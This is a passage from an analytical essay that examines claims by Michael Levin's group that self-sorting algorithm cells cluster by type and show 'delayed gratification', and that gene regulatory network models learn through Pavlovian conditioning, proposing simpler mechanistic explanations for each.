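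A proper repeat of the experiment also has to specify how the cells take turns, which the computer partly determined in the original threaded version. Averaging over 100 runs would even out random variation in the order of turns but would not remove a consistent bias. There could be one, because an insertion cell has to check every cell to its left before it moves, while a bubble cell checks only two. If that extra work gives insertion cells fewer turns, some of the clustering might depend on the software. A version with a fixed, published order of turns would settle this fairly easily.

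Levin has been looking for similar effects in other systems. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast in November 2025 that his group had examined about five, which he called "a small N", and that work on even simpler systems would appear over the following year. He mentioned one-dimensional cellular automata, in which each cell in a row repeatedly updates its state based on its neighbours' states. *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (2026) cites the sorting paper, but it studies an agent in Lenia, a continuous relative of the Game of Life that is much more complicated than a row of sorting numbers.

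The neuroscientist Karl Friston proposed a more direct extension on the Thoughtforms Life Podcast, which is to add some noise to the numbers so that the row never settles, and then watch what the clusters do. This would partly test whether clustering is a goal even in the minimal sense. Zhang and colleagues damaged cells to see whether the row would still sort, but they did not break up clusters partway through a run to see whether the clusters would form again.

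## Why the sorting cells cluster

Zhang and colleagues proposed that clusters form because cells with a more efficient rule reach their places first. These cells sit together until the slower ones catch up and split them apart. This can happen without any cell responding to another cell's algotype.

### Fast cells and slow cells

Rows of selection cells needed fewer than half as many swaps as rows of bubble or insertion cells (1,095.5 on average, against 2,448.8 and 2,482.8). A bubble or insertion swap removes one inversion, which is any pair of numbers in the wrong order, whether or not they are adjacent. A selection swap can span most of the row, and based on these figures it removes about 2.3 inversions on average.

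A row of eight cells shows how this affects the algotypes. S marks a selection cell and B marks a bubble cell. The selection cells make all their moves first, which exaggerates the difference in speed.

| Stage | Row | Matching neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 7B 4S 8S 2B 6B 1S 5S 3B | 3 of 7 |
| After the selection cells have moved | 1S 4S 5S 2B 6B 7B 8S 3B | 4 of 7 |
| Sorted | 1S 2B 3B 4S 5S 6B 7B 8S | 3 of 7 |

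Each selection cell begins by comparing itself with the leftmost cell. If the 1 goes first, it swaps with the 7, which moves to sixth place. The 4 is larger than the 1 in first place, so it moves its target to second place, where it already is. The 5 passes over the 1 and the 4 and swaps with the 8. The 8 is then larger than every value it compares itself with, so its target keeps moving until it reaches the 8's own position.

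After two swaps, selection cells hold three of the four places on the left and bubble cells hold three of the four on the right. Bubble cells need seven more moves to finish, two by the 2 and five by the 3, which bring them back among the selection cells. The example shows how a cell's rule becomes correlated with its position partway through a run, although one extra matching pair in a row of eight could easily be luck.

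A fairly modest correlation is enough to produce the reported figures. Suppose that a share p of the cells in some stretch of the row has one algotype, and that the cells in this stretch are otherwise mixed at random. Two neighbours both have that algotype with probability p × p, and both have the other with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p). The expected aggregation is therefore:

A = p² + (1 − p)²

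An even mix gives 0.5. A mix of 83 to 17 gives 0.69 + 0.03 = 0.72, the highest peak that Zhang and colleagues reported. So if the left half of the row were 83% selection cells and the right half 83% bubble cells, the row would reach that peak with no further structure. Even this overstates the imbalance needed, because the 0.72 is partly due to chance, as it was taken from the highest point of each run. The peak of 0.60 on the averaged curves needs a mix of only about 72 to 28.

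One can also calculate how lopsided a very long row with equal numbers of each kind should become in the extreme case, where the selection cells all move first, starting with the smallest. Each selection cell settles in the next place from the left, unless a bubble cell with a smaller value is there, in which case it skips that place and tries the next. Let x be the fraction of the row filled or skipped so far, and let s be the share of the remaining cells that are bubble cells small enough to skip. Each skip uses up one of these skippable cells, and each selection cell that settles adds one on average, because the next selection cell has a higher value and can skip more. The number of skippable cells, s(1 − x), therefore changes at the rate (1 − s) − s, and the solution is s = x.

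Selection cells then hold nearly every place at the left end, half the places in the middle and almost none at the right end. Averaging the formula across all the places gives an aggregation of 2/3. In the real runs the bubble cells move at the same time, so 2/3 isn't a forecast for those runs. But it is higher than the 60% on the averaged curves, so a difference in speed is large enough to produce the effect.

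Zhang and colleagues write that nobody could predict the clustering in advance, since none of the rules uses a cell's algotype. This seems too strong, because the calculation above uses only the rules, although such a calculation is easier to find once one knows what to look for.

### What the repeated numbers tested

Zhang and colleagues tested the speed explanation on the rows with ten copies of each value. In those rows, clusters lasted to the end only if the mix contained selection cells. They concluded that efficiency can explain the clustering, because selection is the most efficient of the three rules.

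The result fits the hypothesis, but part of it was bound to happen anyway. Equal values never swap, and bubble and insertion cells move only one place at a time, so no 5 can get past another. In a row made up of these two kinds, the ten 5s must therefore finish in the order they started. Computer scientists call such a sort stable. Since the starting order was random, the algotypes within each block of equal numbers are still in random order at the end, and the final aggregation must be about 0.5, regardless of how fast each kind of cell sorts.

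Selection cells can change the order of equal numbers because they jump. A selection cell with the value 5 can pass over several bubble 5s on its way left, and they cannot pass it back. If each block had five cells of each kind, and all its selection cells ended up to the left of all its bubble cells, each block would contain one mismatched pair and each border between blocks would add another, giving an aggregation of 0.81. The reported final values, between 0.65 and 0.71, look like a partial version of this arrangement.

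The lasting clusters therefore depend on jumping, which also makes selection efficient, so the experiment can't separate the clustering from the efficiency. This isn't much of a problem for the general idea, since both are ordinary consequences of how the cells move, but the test was weaker than it looks.

### The small effect between bubble and insertion cells

Rows that mixed bubble and insertion cells clustered slightly more than their control runs did. If clustering depended on differences in total efficiency, this mix should not have clustered, because bubble rows and insertion rows need almost the same number of swaps.

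The totals don't show that bubble and insertion cells differ in where they can move. A bubble cell can move from any position in the row as soon as it is out of order with a neighbour. An insertion cell has to wait until all the cells to its left are in order, so early in a run only the insertion cells near the left end can start a swap.

One possible, untested explanation is that while most insertion cells wait, bubble cells with small values move left and those with large values move right. That would leave more bubble cells near the ends of the row and more insertion cells in the middle. As the ordered stretch grows from the left, the insertion cells start to move and the difference disappears. The timing fits, since clustering in this mix peaked only 21% of the way through the run.

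Waiting might also explain why selection cells cluster more strongly when the other cells are insertion cells rather than bubble cells. The gap in swap counts is nearly the same in both cases, but with insertion cells the clustering peak exceeded its control by 0.12 instead of 0.07 and came at 19% of the run instead of 42%. While the insertion cells wait, the selection cells are almost the only ones moving, which is close to the extreme case above.

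A fairly easy experiment could test whether a difference in speed is enough to cause clustering. Every cell would follow the bubble rule, but half of them would act only on every third turn. If the fast and slow cells clustered, that would show that clustering doesn't require different rules. Testing whether anything else contributes would require mixing two different rules whose cells act at the same speed and can move in the same parts of the row at each stage. Clustering in that mix would be a real problem for the explanation given here.

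### Whether the cells reduce surprise

Levin raised a different possibility on the Thoughtforms Life Podcast, where he asked Friston whether cells might prefer neighbours with their own algotype because such neighbours are more predictable. The cells would then be minimising surprise implicitly, without any code for it. Friston developed the free energy principle, a mathematical framework that describes self-organising systems as if they were minimising surprise about what they sense.

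Friston agreed that one could tell this story, since the moves of a neighbour running the same algorithm are predictable. But he regarded the free energy principle as a description of how things organise themselves, and said that such a description acquires a purpose "in conversation, but only in conversation". He compared this to explaining the motion of the planets by saying that massive bodies are attracted to each other.

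He also raised the simpler possibility that the sorting rules might be minimising different quantities, or the same quantity with different moves available. The second option is very close to the speed explanation. He said he would need to know exactly what the algorithms were.

To make the idea exact, Friston proposed writing down an energy function that sorting minimises, perhaps the sum of the squared differences between neighbouring numbers. This sum is smallest when the row is in order. However, it depends only on the numbers, so it is the same whether the algotypes are clustered or mixed, and minimising it can't explain why similar cells cluster.

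The neuropsychologist Mark Solms independently came up with the predictability explanation on the Thoughtforms Life Podcast, in *Mark Solms and Michael Levin discuss explicit and implicit behavioral drives*. Levin called it "a perfectly reasonable explanation", though he acknowledged that nothing in the algorithm makes predictions. He said his group was testing how many interactions cells have before they cluster, and whether they need to spend time together first.

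Time together seems unlikely to matter in the way this suggests, because a bubble or insertion cell keeps no record of its past neighbours, and a selection cell stores only its target position. If clustering did increase with the number of interactions, it was probably because the sorting had progressed further by then.

It also isn't obvious that a cell's most predictable neighbours would be cells of its own kind. An insertion cell that is waiting its turn starts no swaps, so it is easy for both bubble cells and other insertion cells to predict. The hypothesis still needs an account of what a cell predicts and how.

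Why the cells cluster matters beyond the sorting program. Solms went on to suggest that people are prejudiced partly because they find their own kind more predictable, and he said it sent a chill down his spine to realise how little prospect there was of engineering this out of society. He may be right about people, but if the sorting cells cluster because some of them move faster, their clustering is not evidence for his claim.

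### Separation with and without a preference

Physicists have found several systems in which two kinds of particle separate even though particles of the same kind don't attract each other. The one most like the sorting rows is a simulation by Nunes, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Field-driven dynamical demixing of binary mixtures*. It had 2,600 particles in a two-dimensional box, half of them fast and half slow. All the particles repelled one another in the same way, and the same force pulled them all towards the middle.

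The fast particles reached the centre first and filled it, while slow ones collected along the edges. Nunes and colleagues used a continuum model to follow the mixture for longer and found that the two kinds gradually mixed again. The final state depends only on the forces, which are the same for both kinds, much as the final order of a row depends only on its numbers.

At a much lower temperature, the separation lasted because the crowded band in the middle crystallised before the particles had time to mix. This resembles the version of the sorting experiment with repeated numbers, where clusters survive because equal values cannot swap. The simulations showed no separation when the ratio of the friction on slow particles to that on fast ones was below about 2 (the threshold in the continuum model was about 1.6).

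An external pull towards one place is enough to separate things that move at different speeds. *Dynamical demixing of a binary mixture under sedimentation* (2018) reports the same kind of separation in particles that differ only in how fast they sink.

Particles can separate even without a common destination. Weber, Weber and Frey (2015), in *Binary Mixtures of Particles with Different Diffusivities Demix*, simulated 500 "hot" particles, which diffuse quickly, and 500 "cold" ones, which diffuse a thousand times more slowly. The particles were all the same size and only repelled one another, but the cold ones still packed into a single cluster. When two cold particles are close, hot particles keep colliding with them from all sides, which tends to hold the pair together. Weber and colleagues call this an effective attraction.

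This second mechanism is probably a poor model of the sorting rows, because the cold cluster is permanent and needs some empty space. *Demixing in binary mixtures with differential diffusivity at high density* (2023) reports that, for some ratios of diffusivity, the particles stay mixed when they are packed very tightly, and a row of sorting cells has no gaps. The more general point, that different rates of movement can separate two kinds of thing, still applies. *Emergence of Dynamical Anisotropy induced by Demixing in a Binary System* (2026) again attributes separation solely to a large difference in diffusivity.

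Clustering arises differently in the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Agents from two groups occupy squares on a grid, and each moves if the share of its neighbours from its own group is below a threshold. Even a mild preference for one's own group can produce a highly segregated grid. The program doesn't specify the degree of segregation, but it does specify the preference that leads to it.

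Changing the labels shows the difference between the two cases. If an experimenter changes the groups of an agent's neighbours in Schelling's model, the agent's decision to move or stay may change. A sorting cell's next decision stays the same if the experimenter changes its neighbours' algotypes but not their values. Zhang and colleagues write that the cells act as though they had "a strong affinity for each other", but only the agents in Schelling's model have such an affinity.

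### Whether the experiment changed the subject

The speed explanation also helps with Hall's objection that Levin is no longer studying the original algorithms. The objection is a little unfair as a criticism of the paper, because Zhang and colleagues say in their abstract that they drop two standard assumptions, central control and reliable hardware. They also call the new versions cell-view sorting and state that mixing algorithms in this way is impossible in the classic version, so a reader would not conclude that ordinary bubble sort clusters.

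If speed explains the clustering, the finding is about mixtures of rules. A podcast listener might instead think it reveals a hidden tendency in bubble sort, especially after hearing that nobody had spotted the behaviour because "no one ever bothered to look". The description of Hall's episode highlights that claim.

The clustering was also less obvious in advance than vladiim suggests, because Nunes and colleagues found that particles with only slightly different mobilities did not separate at all.

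### Whether a by-product can be a motive

A motive can have an explanation. Hunger, for example, has a detailed physiological one and still motivates people to eat. The problem with calling clustering a motive is that the speed explanation supports the suspicion that clustering is only an effect of the swaps.

The sorting cells cluster the way fast runners do in a marathon. Fast runners end up near each other whether or not they enjoy each other's company. A runner who slows down to stay with a friend is different, because the friend's position affects how the runner runs.

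Levin suggested to Friston that the cells' tendency to cluster could be treated as a "hidden motivation", like one an observer may discover in a psychiatric patient. The observer finds an extra goal that appears in neither the patient's own account of why he acts as he does nor the policies he seems to follow. Friston thought the idea sensible. But a therapist who suspects a hidden motive would expect it to change what the patient does, for instance by leading him to turn down a job he says he wants, whereas a sorting cell never passes up a swap to stay with its own kind.

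Levin could still appeal to his test of origin, which the clustering passes because nobody designed, trained or selected the cells to cluster. But particles that separate as they sink in a jar of water pass it too. Levin sees agency as a matter of degree and might accept this, but "motivation" would then apply to many things that physicists already describe well without the term.

The rules also imply that clustering is not a goal in the minimal sense in one case, a finished row with repeated numbers. If cells of equal value are exchanged until the algotypes are thoroughly mixed, the numbers are still in order and no rule swaps equal values, so the clusters never come back.

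The outcome of scrambling the algotypes partway through a run is less certain. If the speed explanation is right, clustering would recover only as far as the remaining disorder let the faster cells pull ahead again, so a late scramble would produce a weaker recovery than an early one.

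## Sorting around cells that will not move

Zhang and colleagues also report that their rows can sort around a damaged cell without any code for doing so. The row becomes less orderly for a while and then more orderly. The researchers call this delayed gratification and consider it an important aspect of intelligence. Levin said on the Thoughtforms Life Podcast that the algorithms "back off" when they come to a barrier, move other numbers around and eventually get past it.

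Unlike clustering, this behaviour would help with the sorting. The claim is that the program finds its own way to do what its programmers wanted.

### The same end by different means

The test comes from the psychologist William James, in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). Iron filings fly towards a magnet, but if a card covers the magnet's poles, they press against the card and never go round it. Romeo heads for Juliet just as directly, but if a wall separates them, he climbs it or finds another way. "With the lover it is the end which is fixed", James wrote, while the path can change indefinitely. Air bubbles that rise into an upturned jar of water stay trapped there, whereas a frog swims back down and escapes under the rim.

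James took the pursuit of future ends, with a choice of means, as the mark of a mind. Blind mechanisms such as digestion also produce useful results, so he described a stricter test in which an experimenter alters the machinery. If acid irritates the right knee of a headless frog, the right foot wipes it off. If the experimenter amputates that foot, the frog will often use the left one. James left open whether this showed intelligence in the frog's spinal cord.

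Zhang and colleagues froze some of the cells. A movable frozen cell never starts a swap, but other cells can swap with it. An immovable frozen cell stays where it is whatever the other cells do.

### How well the damaged rows sorted

The self-sorting rows ended with fewer errors than the ordinary, centrally controlled versions. An error is a cell with a smaller value than the cell before it. The table gives the average number of errors over 100 runs for two of the three rules.

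| Rule and type of damage | 1 frozen cell | 2 frozen cells | 3 frozen cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bubble, movable | 0 | 0.8 | 2.64 |
| Bubble, immovable | 1.91 | 3.72 | 5.37 |
| Selection, movable | 2.24 | 4.36 | 13.24 |
| Selection, immovable | 1.0 | 1.96 | 2.91 |

Bubble cells sort perfectly with one movable frozen cell because either of two misordered neighbours can start the swap. A pair gets stuck only if both of its cells are frozen. Three frozen cells can therefore leave at most two errors, so the reported average of 2.64 is puzzling. Perhaps some runs stopped before sorting was finished, or the program differs from the printed rule.

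Bubble cells can swap only with their neighbours, so they cannot get past an immovable cell, and each side of the row is sorted separately. If the 4 is frozen in the row 5 7 6 4 1 3 2, the row ends as 5 6 7 4 1 2 3. This row has only two errors, 7 before 4 and 4 before 1, although the 4 is the only number in its proper place.

If nothing gets past the frozen cell, a row of 100 should end with 1.90 errors on average, almost exactly what Zhang and colleagues found. About 35% of the original inversions would remain, so the low error count makes the row look much better sorted than it is. These cells behave like James's iron filings, which press against the card covering a magnet and never go around it.

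Selection cells do better because they can jump over an immovable cell and end up in order around it, with about one error for each frozen cell. When a single frozen cell is in the wrong place, no arrangement of the other cells would have fewer errors. Oddly, selection cells make more errors when the frozen cells are movable. This is probably because smaller cells push a movable frozen cell to the right, into a position that other cells' targets have already passed, and it cannot move itself back.

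### The delayed-gratification index

To measure delayed gratification, Zhang and colleagues compare each fall in Sortedness with the rise that follows it:

index = (rise − fall) / fall

If Sortedness falls by 2 points and then rises by 3, the index is 0.5. One of their figure captions leaves out the subtraction, which would make every value larger by 1, but a calculation below supports the version given here. The average values for the self-sorting rows were:

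| Rule | No frozen cells | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bubble | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| Insertion | 1.10 | 1.13 | 1.15 | 1.19 |

Selection had the highest index of the three rules, but showed no clear trend as the number of frozen cells increased.

The centrally controlled versions also show delayed gratification, so whatever the index measures does not require cells that move themselves. Central control changed the index by only 0.03 for insertion sort, lowered it by 0.16 for bubble sort, and raised it by 2.77 for selection sort.

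Zhang and colleagues recognised that a random walker also moves away from its goal sometimes, so a fall followed by a rise proves little. They therefore tested whether the index increased with the number of frozen cells. It did for bubble and insertion sort, and they concluded that these algorithms "do more backtracking when faced with defective cells". This was a sensible check, because backtracking unrelated to the frozen cells would not necessarily change as their number increased. They also point out that their algorithms contain no randomness that could get a row out of a dead end by chance.

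Still, the index is above zero even when every cell can move. In the undamaged row 2 4 1 3, three of the four cells are in the right order relative to the cell before them (the first cell always counts as correct), so Sortedness is 75%. The only neighbours in the wrong order are the 4 and the 1, and swapping them gives 2 1 4 3, which lowers Sortedness to 50%. Under the insertion rule, the row then goes through 1 2 4 3 (75%) to 1 2 3 4 (100%). Sortedness has fallen by 25 points and risen by 50, so the index is 1.

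Swapping two misordered neighbours lowers Sortedness whenever the cells on either side of the pair both have values between the two being swapped. In a randomly shuffled row, about one in six of the swaps that the bubble rule allows lower it in this way.

### A measure that never gets worse

Sortedness falls in this example because it compares each cell only with the one before it, so it does not register progress between cells that are further apart. The row 2 4 1 3 has three inversions (2 and 1, 4 and 1, 4 and 3). After the swap, the row is 2 1 4 3, which has only two inversions but a lower Sortedness.

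Every swap of misordered neighbours removes exactly one inversion, as the earlier swap counts suggested. The swap puts those two cells in the right order. No other cell stands between them, so every other cell stays on the same side of both, and no other pair changes order. Bubble and insertion cells make only swaps of this kind, so their inversion count can never rise. Frozen cells can stop the count from falling by preventing swaps, but they cannot cause a swap between cells that are already in the right order.

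Selection cells swap over longer distances. A selection cell's target starts at the left end and moves right only when it meets a smaller value or a frozen cell, so it never passes the cell's own position. Each swap therefore moves a smaller value left and a larger value right. This corrects the order of the swapped pair, but it can also affect the cells in between.

Suppose a swap exchanges a 5 on the left with a 3 on the right. If there is a 4 between them, it was out of order with both and is now in order with both, so two more inversions disappear. A 6 between them was out of order with the 3 before the swap and is out of order with the 5 afterwards, so its contribution stays the same. The same goes for a 2. If m is the number of cells in between whose values lie between the two being swapped:

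inversions removed = 1 + 2m

This is always at least one, so selection cells never retreat on this measure either.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate delayed gratification with a selection cell with the value 3. A frozen cell occupies the third place, so the 3 swaps into the fourth instead. Sortedness falls, then recovers when the 5 and the 6 swap. The following row fits their description, with parentheses marking the frozen cell.

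| Row | Sortedness | Inversions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 2 (4) 5 6 3 | 83% | 3 |
| 1 2 (4) 3 6 5 | 67% | 2 |
| 1 2 (4) 3 5 6 | 83% | 1 |

The row's Sortedness is no higher at the end than at the start, and its index is 0. But the number of inversions falls at each step, leaving only one, which is unavoidable because the 4 cannot move.

The inversion count would also serve as the energy function that Friston asked for on the Thoughtforms Life Podcast. His own suggestion, the sum of squared differences, can go up during sorting. It is 3 for the row 4 3 2 1 and rises to 9 if the 3 and the 2 swap first. The same swap lowers the inversion count from 6 to 5, and the count reaches 0 only when the row is in order.

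Romeo normally goes straight towards Juliet, and he has to give that up when he meets the wall. The sorting cells give up nothing comparable when Sortedness falls, because they never followed Sortedness. They follow comparisons between values, and they never make a swap that those comparisons oppose. Someone could object that I have chosen a measure that suits my argument, since Romeo never retreats either if one measures the distance along the route he actually takes. But he doesn't normally follow that route, whereas the cells follow the same comparisons throughout.

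A row of three cells would be enough to test for a real retreat. Suppose the row is 2 1 3, and the 2 and the 1 are both frozen but movable. Only the 3 can start a swap, and it is already in the right place. If it could swap with any cell, it could sort the row by swapping with the 2 (3 1 2), then with the 1 (1 3 2), and then with the 2 again (1 2 3). The first swap raises the number of inversions from one to two, and the row can't be sorted without such an increase. None of the three rules allows the 3 to make a swap like that, so the row stays as it is.

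### Why the index rises with damage

The trend with damage still needs an explanation, and for insertion sort one can calculate it. Sortedness often drops by one cell when a new cell sets off into the sorted stretch on the left, and recovers when that cell reaches its place, as with the 1 in 2 4 1 3. For n different numbers in random order, the average number of these falls is:

falls = n/2 − (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(n − 1))

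For 100 cells, this gives 44.8 falls. About half of the 99 neighbouring pairs start in the wrong order, so a complete sort raises Sortedness by 49.5 cells overall. Every fall is one cell deep, so the average index is roughly the overall gain divided by the number of falls, which is 49.5 / 44.8, or 1.10. Zhang and colleagues report the same value for undamaged rows.

The same calculation gives 1.19 for an undamaged row of 50 cells. Shorter rows have a higher index because they have fewer falls relative to their gains, and an immovable frozen cell effectively cuts a long row into shorter ones. If the frozen cells were immovable and each stretch between them sorted itself, the index should be about 1.14 with one frozen cell, 1.17 with two and 1.20 with three. The reported values are 1.13, 1.15 and 1.19.

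On this account, the damaged rows backtrack less, with the expected number of falls dropping from about 45 to 42, 39 and then 37. The index rises anyway because it divides by the amount lost, so it measures how much the rows gain from backtracking relative to what they lose, rather than the amount of backtracking. The trend for bubble sort probably has a similar cause, since bubble cells cannot pass an immovable cell either, but the calculation is harder and I am less confident in it.

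The index does change with damage, as Zhang and colleagues say, but it can do so without the cells switching strategy when they meet a frozen cell.

### Whether the cells use feedback

Zhang and colleagues describe the cells' algorithms as "purely open-loop with no feedback", and consider the results more remarkable for that reason. An open-loop controller carries out its instructions regardless of their effect, like a toaster that runs for two minutes however brown the bread is. A closed-loop controller, such as a thermostat, keeps measuring what it controls and acts on the measurements.

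Solms asked Levin on the Thoughtforms Life Podcast whether the algorithm aims for a sorted sequence or just follows the coded steps. Levin replied, "It's the steps," and added that no part of the logic checks whether a move worked or how the sorting is going.

This is right about the row as a whole, and the lack of monitoring even helps, as Zhang and colleagues suggest. A program that blocked any swap lowering Sortedness would get stuck at 2 4 1 3, because the only misordered neighbours are 4 and 1, and swapping them lowers Sortedness.

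But each cell compares its value with other cells' values before it moves, and those comparisons reflect the effects of earlier moves. Given 3 2 1, an open-loop sorter could instead work out a list of swaps in advance (first and second place, second and third, first and second again) and carry them out without checking the row. If the first swap failed, the second would produce 3 1 2 and the third would produce 1 3 2. Bubble cells in that order would compare the 3 with the 2 and swap them.

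A bubble cell doesn't need to check whether its last swap worked, because its next comparison takes the result into account. Similarly, a thermostat just reads the temperature again, without checking whether the boiler responded.

Programmers use this property. The blog Entropic Thoughts describes an application whose data kept changing and never had time for a full sort. It recommends bubble sort because the algorithm's central step keeps no record of earlier progress, so it can continue from whatever order the data is in. A precomputed list of swaps would be useless for data that keeps changing.

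Zhang and colleagues also write that the code has no explicit steps to handle a cell that disobeys. This is true of the bubble rule, but their results suggest the other two rules need such a step. In the example with the frozen 4, the printed selection rule advances the 3's target only if the cell there has a smaller value. Since 4 is larger than 3, the 3 should keep trying to move into the third place forever. For it to try the fourth place instead, the program must respond in some way to the failed swap.

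The insertion rule has a similar problem. A cell may move only if all the cells to its left are in order. If a frozen cell is stuck just after a larger one, every cell further right should wait forever. A single movable frozen cell would then leave more than 20 errors on average, but Zhang and colleagues rank insertion between bubble and selection, which puts its average at no more than 2.24. The program probably skips frozen cells when it checks the order. If so, a programmer wrote in a modest allowance for damage.

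### A prescribed end and an unprescribed route

Sorted order is a goal in the minimal sense, because the rows can reach it even when some moves fail. They can do this because the cells' comparisons provide feedback. How much damage the rows can tolerate depends on the rule. One movable frozen cell doesn't change the final order of a bubble row, but one immovable cell can leave half the numbers on the wrong side.

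Zhang and colleagues set sorted order as the goal. No instruction calls for the temporary falls in Sortedness, but they occur on the way to the result that the rules were chosen to produce. The frozen-cell experiments give no evidence of a second aim. Samuel could have accepted all of this, as he accepted that his checkers program found its own weights.

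## Gene-network models that learn without a learning rule

Learning is closer than clustering to what most people mean by cognition. Levin and his colleagues report that simulated gene networks can learn much as Pavlov's dogs did. Samuel's checkers program improved because he had written a rule for changing its weights, but the biologists who wrote the gene-network models gave them no learning rule, and the models' equations never change.

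### How fixed equations can hold a memory

A gene is active when a cell is using it to make a product, usually a protein. Some proteins raise or lower the activity of other genes, and a gene regulatory network is a set of genes that affect one another in this way. A model of such a network has a variable for each gene, called a node, and an equation that gives the node's next value based on the current values of the nodes that affect it. Nodes are either on or off in a Boolean model, while in a continuous model they have amounts that rise and fall at rates given by differential equations.

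The equations fix the strength of each effect, so experience can change only the current values of the nodes.

In Pavlov's experiments, food made a dog salivate and a bell did not. After the dog had met the two together, the bell alone was enough. Psychologists call the food the unconditioned stimulus, the bell the neutral stimulus and the salivation the response. Levin and Biswas (2022), in *Methods For Modulating The Function Of Biological Regulatory Networks*, a patent application, show how a small Boolean network can behave in the same way if it has a fourth node for memory. These two rules fit their description:

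memory (next) = memory OR (food AND bell)

response (next) = food OR (memory AND bell)

The table shows the nodes after each stage has had time to settle.

| Stage | Food | Bell | Memory | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell alone | off | on | off | off |
| Food alone | on | off | off | on |
| Both together | on | on | on | on |
| Rest | off | off | on | off |
| Bell alone again | off | on | on | on |

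The bell has no effect in the first row but triggers the response in the last, under the same rules. The only difference is that the memory node is now on, and it stays on because its own rule refers to it. A dog gradually stops salivating if the bell keeps ringing without food, but this network can't unlearn the association because nothing in its two rules can turn the memory off.

Continuous models can do something similar if they have more than one stable state. The set of starting points that lead to a given stable state is its basin of attraction. In an example from Levin and Biswas, the bell alone leads to a low or high response, depending on whether an internal variable starts above a threshold. Pairing the bell with food pushes the variable over the threshold, into the other basin. Biologists describe cell memory in these terms. *Improvement of the memory function of a mutual repression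 network* defines it as a switch to another steady state that outlasts the signal.

### A search through every combination

Researchers had already modelled conditioning in chemistry. *Associative learning in biochemical networks* (2007) describes a simulated vessel of replicating molecules that keeps an imprint of two growth factors if they arrive together. Levin's group instead looked for learning in published models that biologists had written for other purposes, such as describing the cell cycle. *Gene regulatory networks exhibit several kinds of memory* (Biswas, Manicka and colleagues, 2021) reports the Boolean survey, and the patent application gives details of this work.

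The models don't label which node is the unconditioned stimulus, which is the neutral stimulus and which is the response, so the program tries every assignment of these three roles. A network with N nodes has N × (N − 1) × (N − 2) assignments, which is 720 for ten nodes and 13,800 for 25. The program keeps an assignment only if the unconditioned stimulus changes the response and the neutral stimulus does not. It then holds the chosen stimuli in a changed state for a while, releases them, and tests for five kinds of memory.

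| Kind of memory | Stimulus during training | What has to happen afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditioned-stimulus | Unconditioned only | The response stays changed |
| Pairing | Both | The response stays changed |
| Transfer | Unconditioned only | The neutral stimulus now triggers the response |
| Associative | Both | The neutral stimulus now triggers the response |
| Consolidation | Both | The neutral stimulus triggers the response, but only after a further rest |

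Only associative and consolidation memory resemble Pavlov's result. The Boolean procedure sensibly excludes transfer memory from both categories, since a bell that triggers the response after food alone has not been associated with anything.

Of the 35 biological networks in the Boolean survey, 32 had some kind of memory. The other three had no usable assignment to test. Unconditioned-stimulus memory was the most common kind, followed by transfer memory, while associative memory appeared in only five networks. One of those five was a model of neuroblastoma, a childhood cancer. At first, the gene WEE1 could activate PP2A but the gene TPX2 could not. After the program had activated WEE1 and TPX2 together, TPX2 could activate PP2A alone.

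Biswas, Clawson and Levin (2022), in *Learning in Transcriptional Network Models*, repeated the search on 35 continuous models, which included networks of proteins as well as genes. They found memory in 31 of them, although they write in their discussion that every model had some. Three of the four models in which they found none had fewer than four nodes.

These totals are less impressive than they sound, because a network counts if a single assignment works. If each of a ten-node network's 720 assignments had an independent 1% chance of passing by luck, at least one would almost certainly pass. The assignments are not independent, and many fail the first check, but the share of assignments that work is still more informative than the number of networks with at least one success. Levin's group also compared these shares with those of random networks, which is the right way to address this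 problem.

Some of the memories in the continuous models may also arise only because the stimulus adds protein that the model cannot remove. The simplest example that Biswas and colleagues give has three nodes, which are forms of one protein with different numbers of phosphate groups attached. The program holds one form at 100 times its normal maximum and then releases it. Another form keeps rising afterwards, so the network passes the test for unconditioned-stimulus memory. Biswas and colleagues suggest that a feedback loop may be responsible. But if the reactions only convert the protein from one form to another, as they do in many models of this kind, the added protein stays in the system, which would explain the lasting change. Comparing the total amount of protein before and after the stimulus would show whether this is what happens.

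Their test for habituation, a response that weakens with repetition, raises a similar doubt. All 27 of the models they could test showed it for at least one pair of nodes. But in the example they illustrate, the stimulus node never returned to its original level, so the program could not stimulate it as strongly the next time. That weaker stimulus could explain the weaker response, and an animal researcher would want to rule it out before calling the result habituation.

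### What the random networks show

For the Boolean survey, Levin and Biswas made 100 randomised versions of each biological network, 3,500 in all, keeping the number of nodes and the number of inputs to each node but randomising the connections and rules. The biological networks generally had more memory than their randomised versions. This difference appeared more often for unconditioned-stimulus and transfer memory than for the other kinds, which makes it weaker evidence about conditioning. Levin and Biswas also built 500 random networks from scratch, with between 5 and 25 nodes, and found every kind of memory among those with 15 nodes or more.

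Biswas and colleagues also compared their continuous models with 500 random ones of ten nodes each. Most kinds of memory were again more common in the biological models. However, the biological models follow the rates of particular chemical reactions, while the random ones use a general formula for gene activity in which every amount decays. If some of the biological models conserve their total protein, they could retain the effect of a stimulus in a way that the random models cannot. A fairer comparison would randomise the biological equations themselves.

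The random networks did better on one test, which measured whether a network could keep two associations. When the program trained the associations one after the other, every biological and random network lost both. When it trained them at the same time, roughly half of the random networks and two biological networks kept both for some assignments.

Levin and Biswas suggest that evolution has favoured networks with memory, either for the memory itself or for some other useful trait linked to it. If so, the biological networks fail the test of origin in Levin's wider argument, and the memory in the random networks is better evidence for that argument because those networks have no evolutionary history.

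### Whether several stable states explain the learning

A permanent memory requires more than one possible long-term state. If a model always returns to the same steady state, then after a long enough rest, a trained copy and an untrained copy will have identical values and follow identical equations, so they must respond to the bell in the same way. Any earlier difference came only from slow recovery. This may account for some of the reported memories, since 12 of the 30 continuous models with unconditioned-stimulus memory lost more than half of it over longer periods, and eight lost all of it.

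The different long-term conditions need not be separate steady states. Sevlever, Waisman and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent memory in network topologies following temporary stimuli*, found that circuits with two stable states hold long-term memories well, but that an oscillating circuit can also store a past signal in the timing of its cycle. Protein that cannot leave would be another way to store a past signal.

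Having several stable states explains why a change lasts, but not why it is an association. The change is an association only if pairing the stimuli moves the network into a state where the bell triggers the response, and neither stimulus can cause that move alone. This arrangement is fairly uncommon, since most of the Boolean networks had some memory but only one in seven had associative memory.

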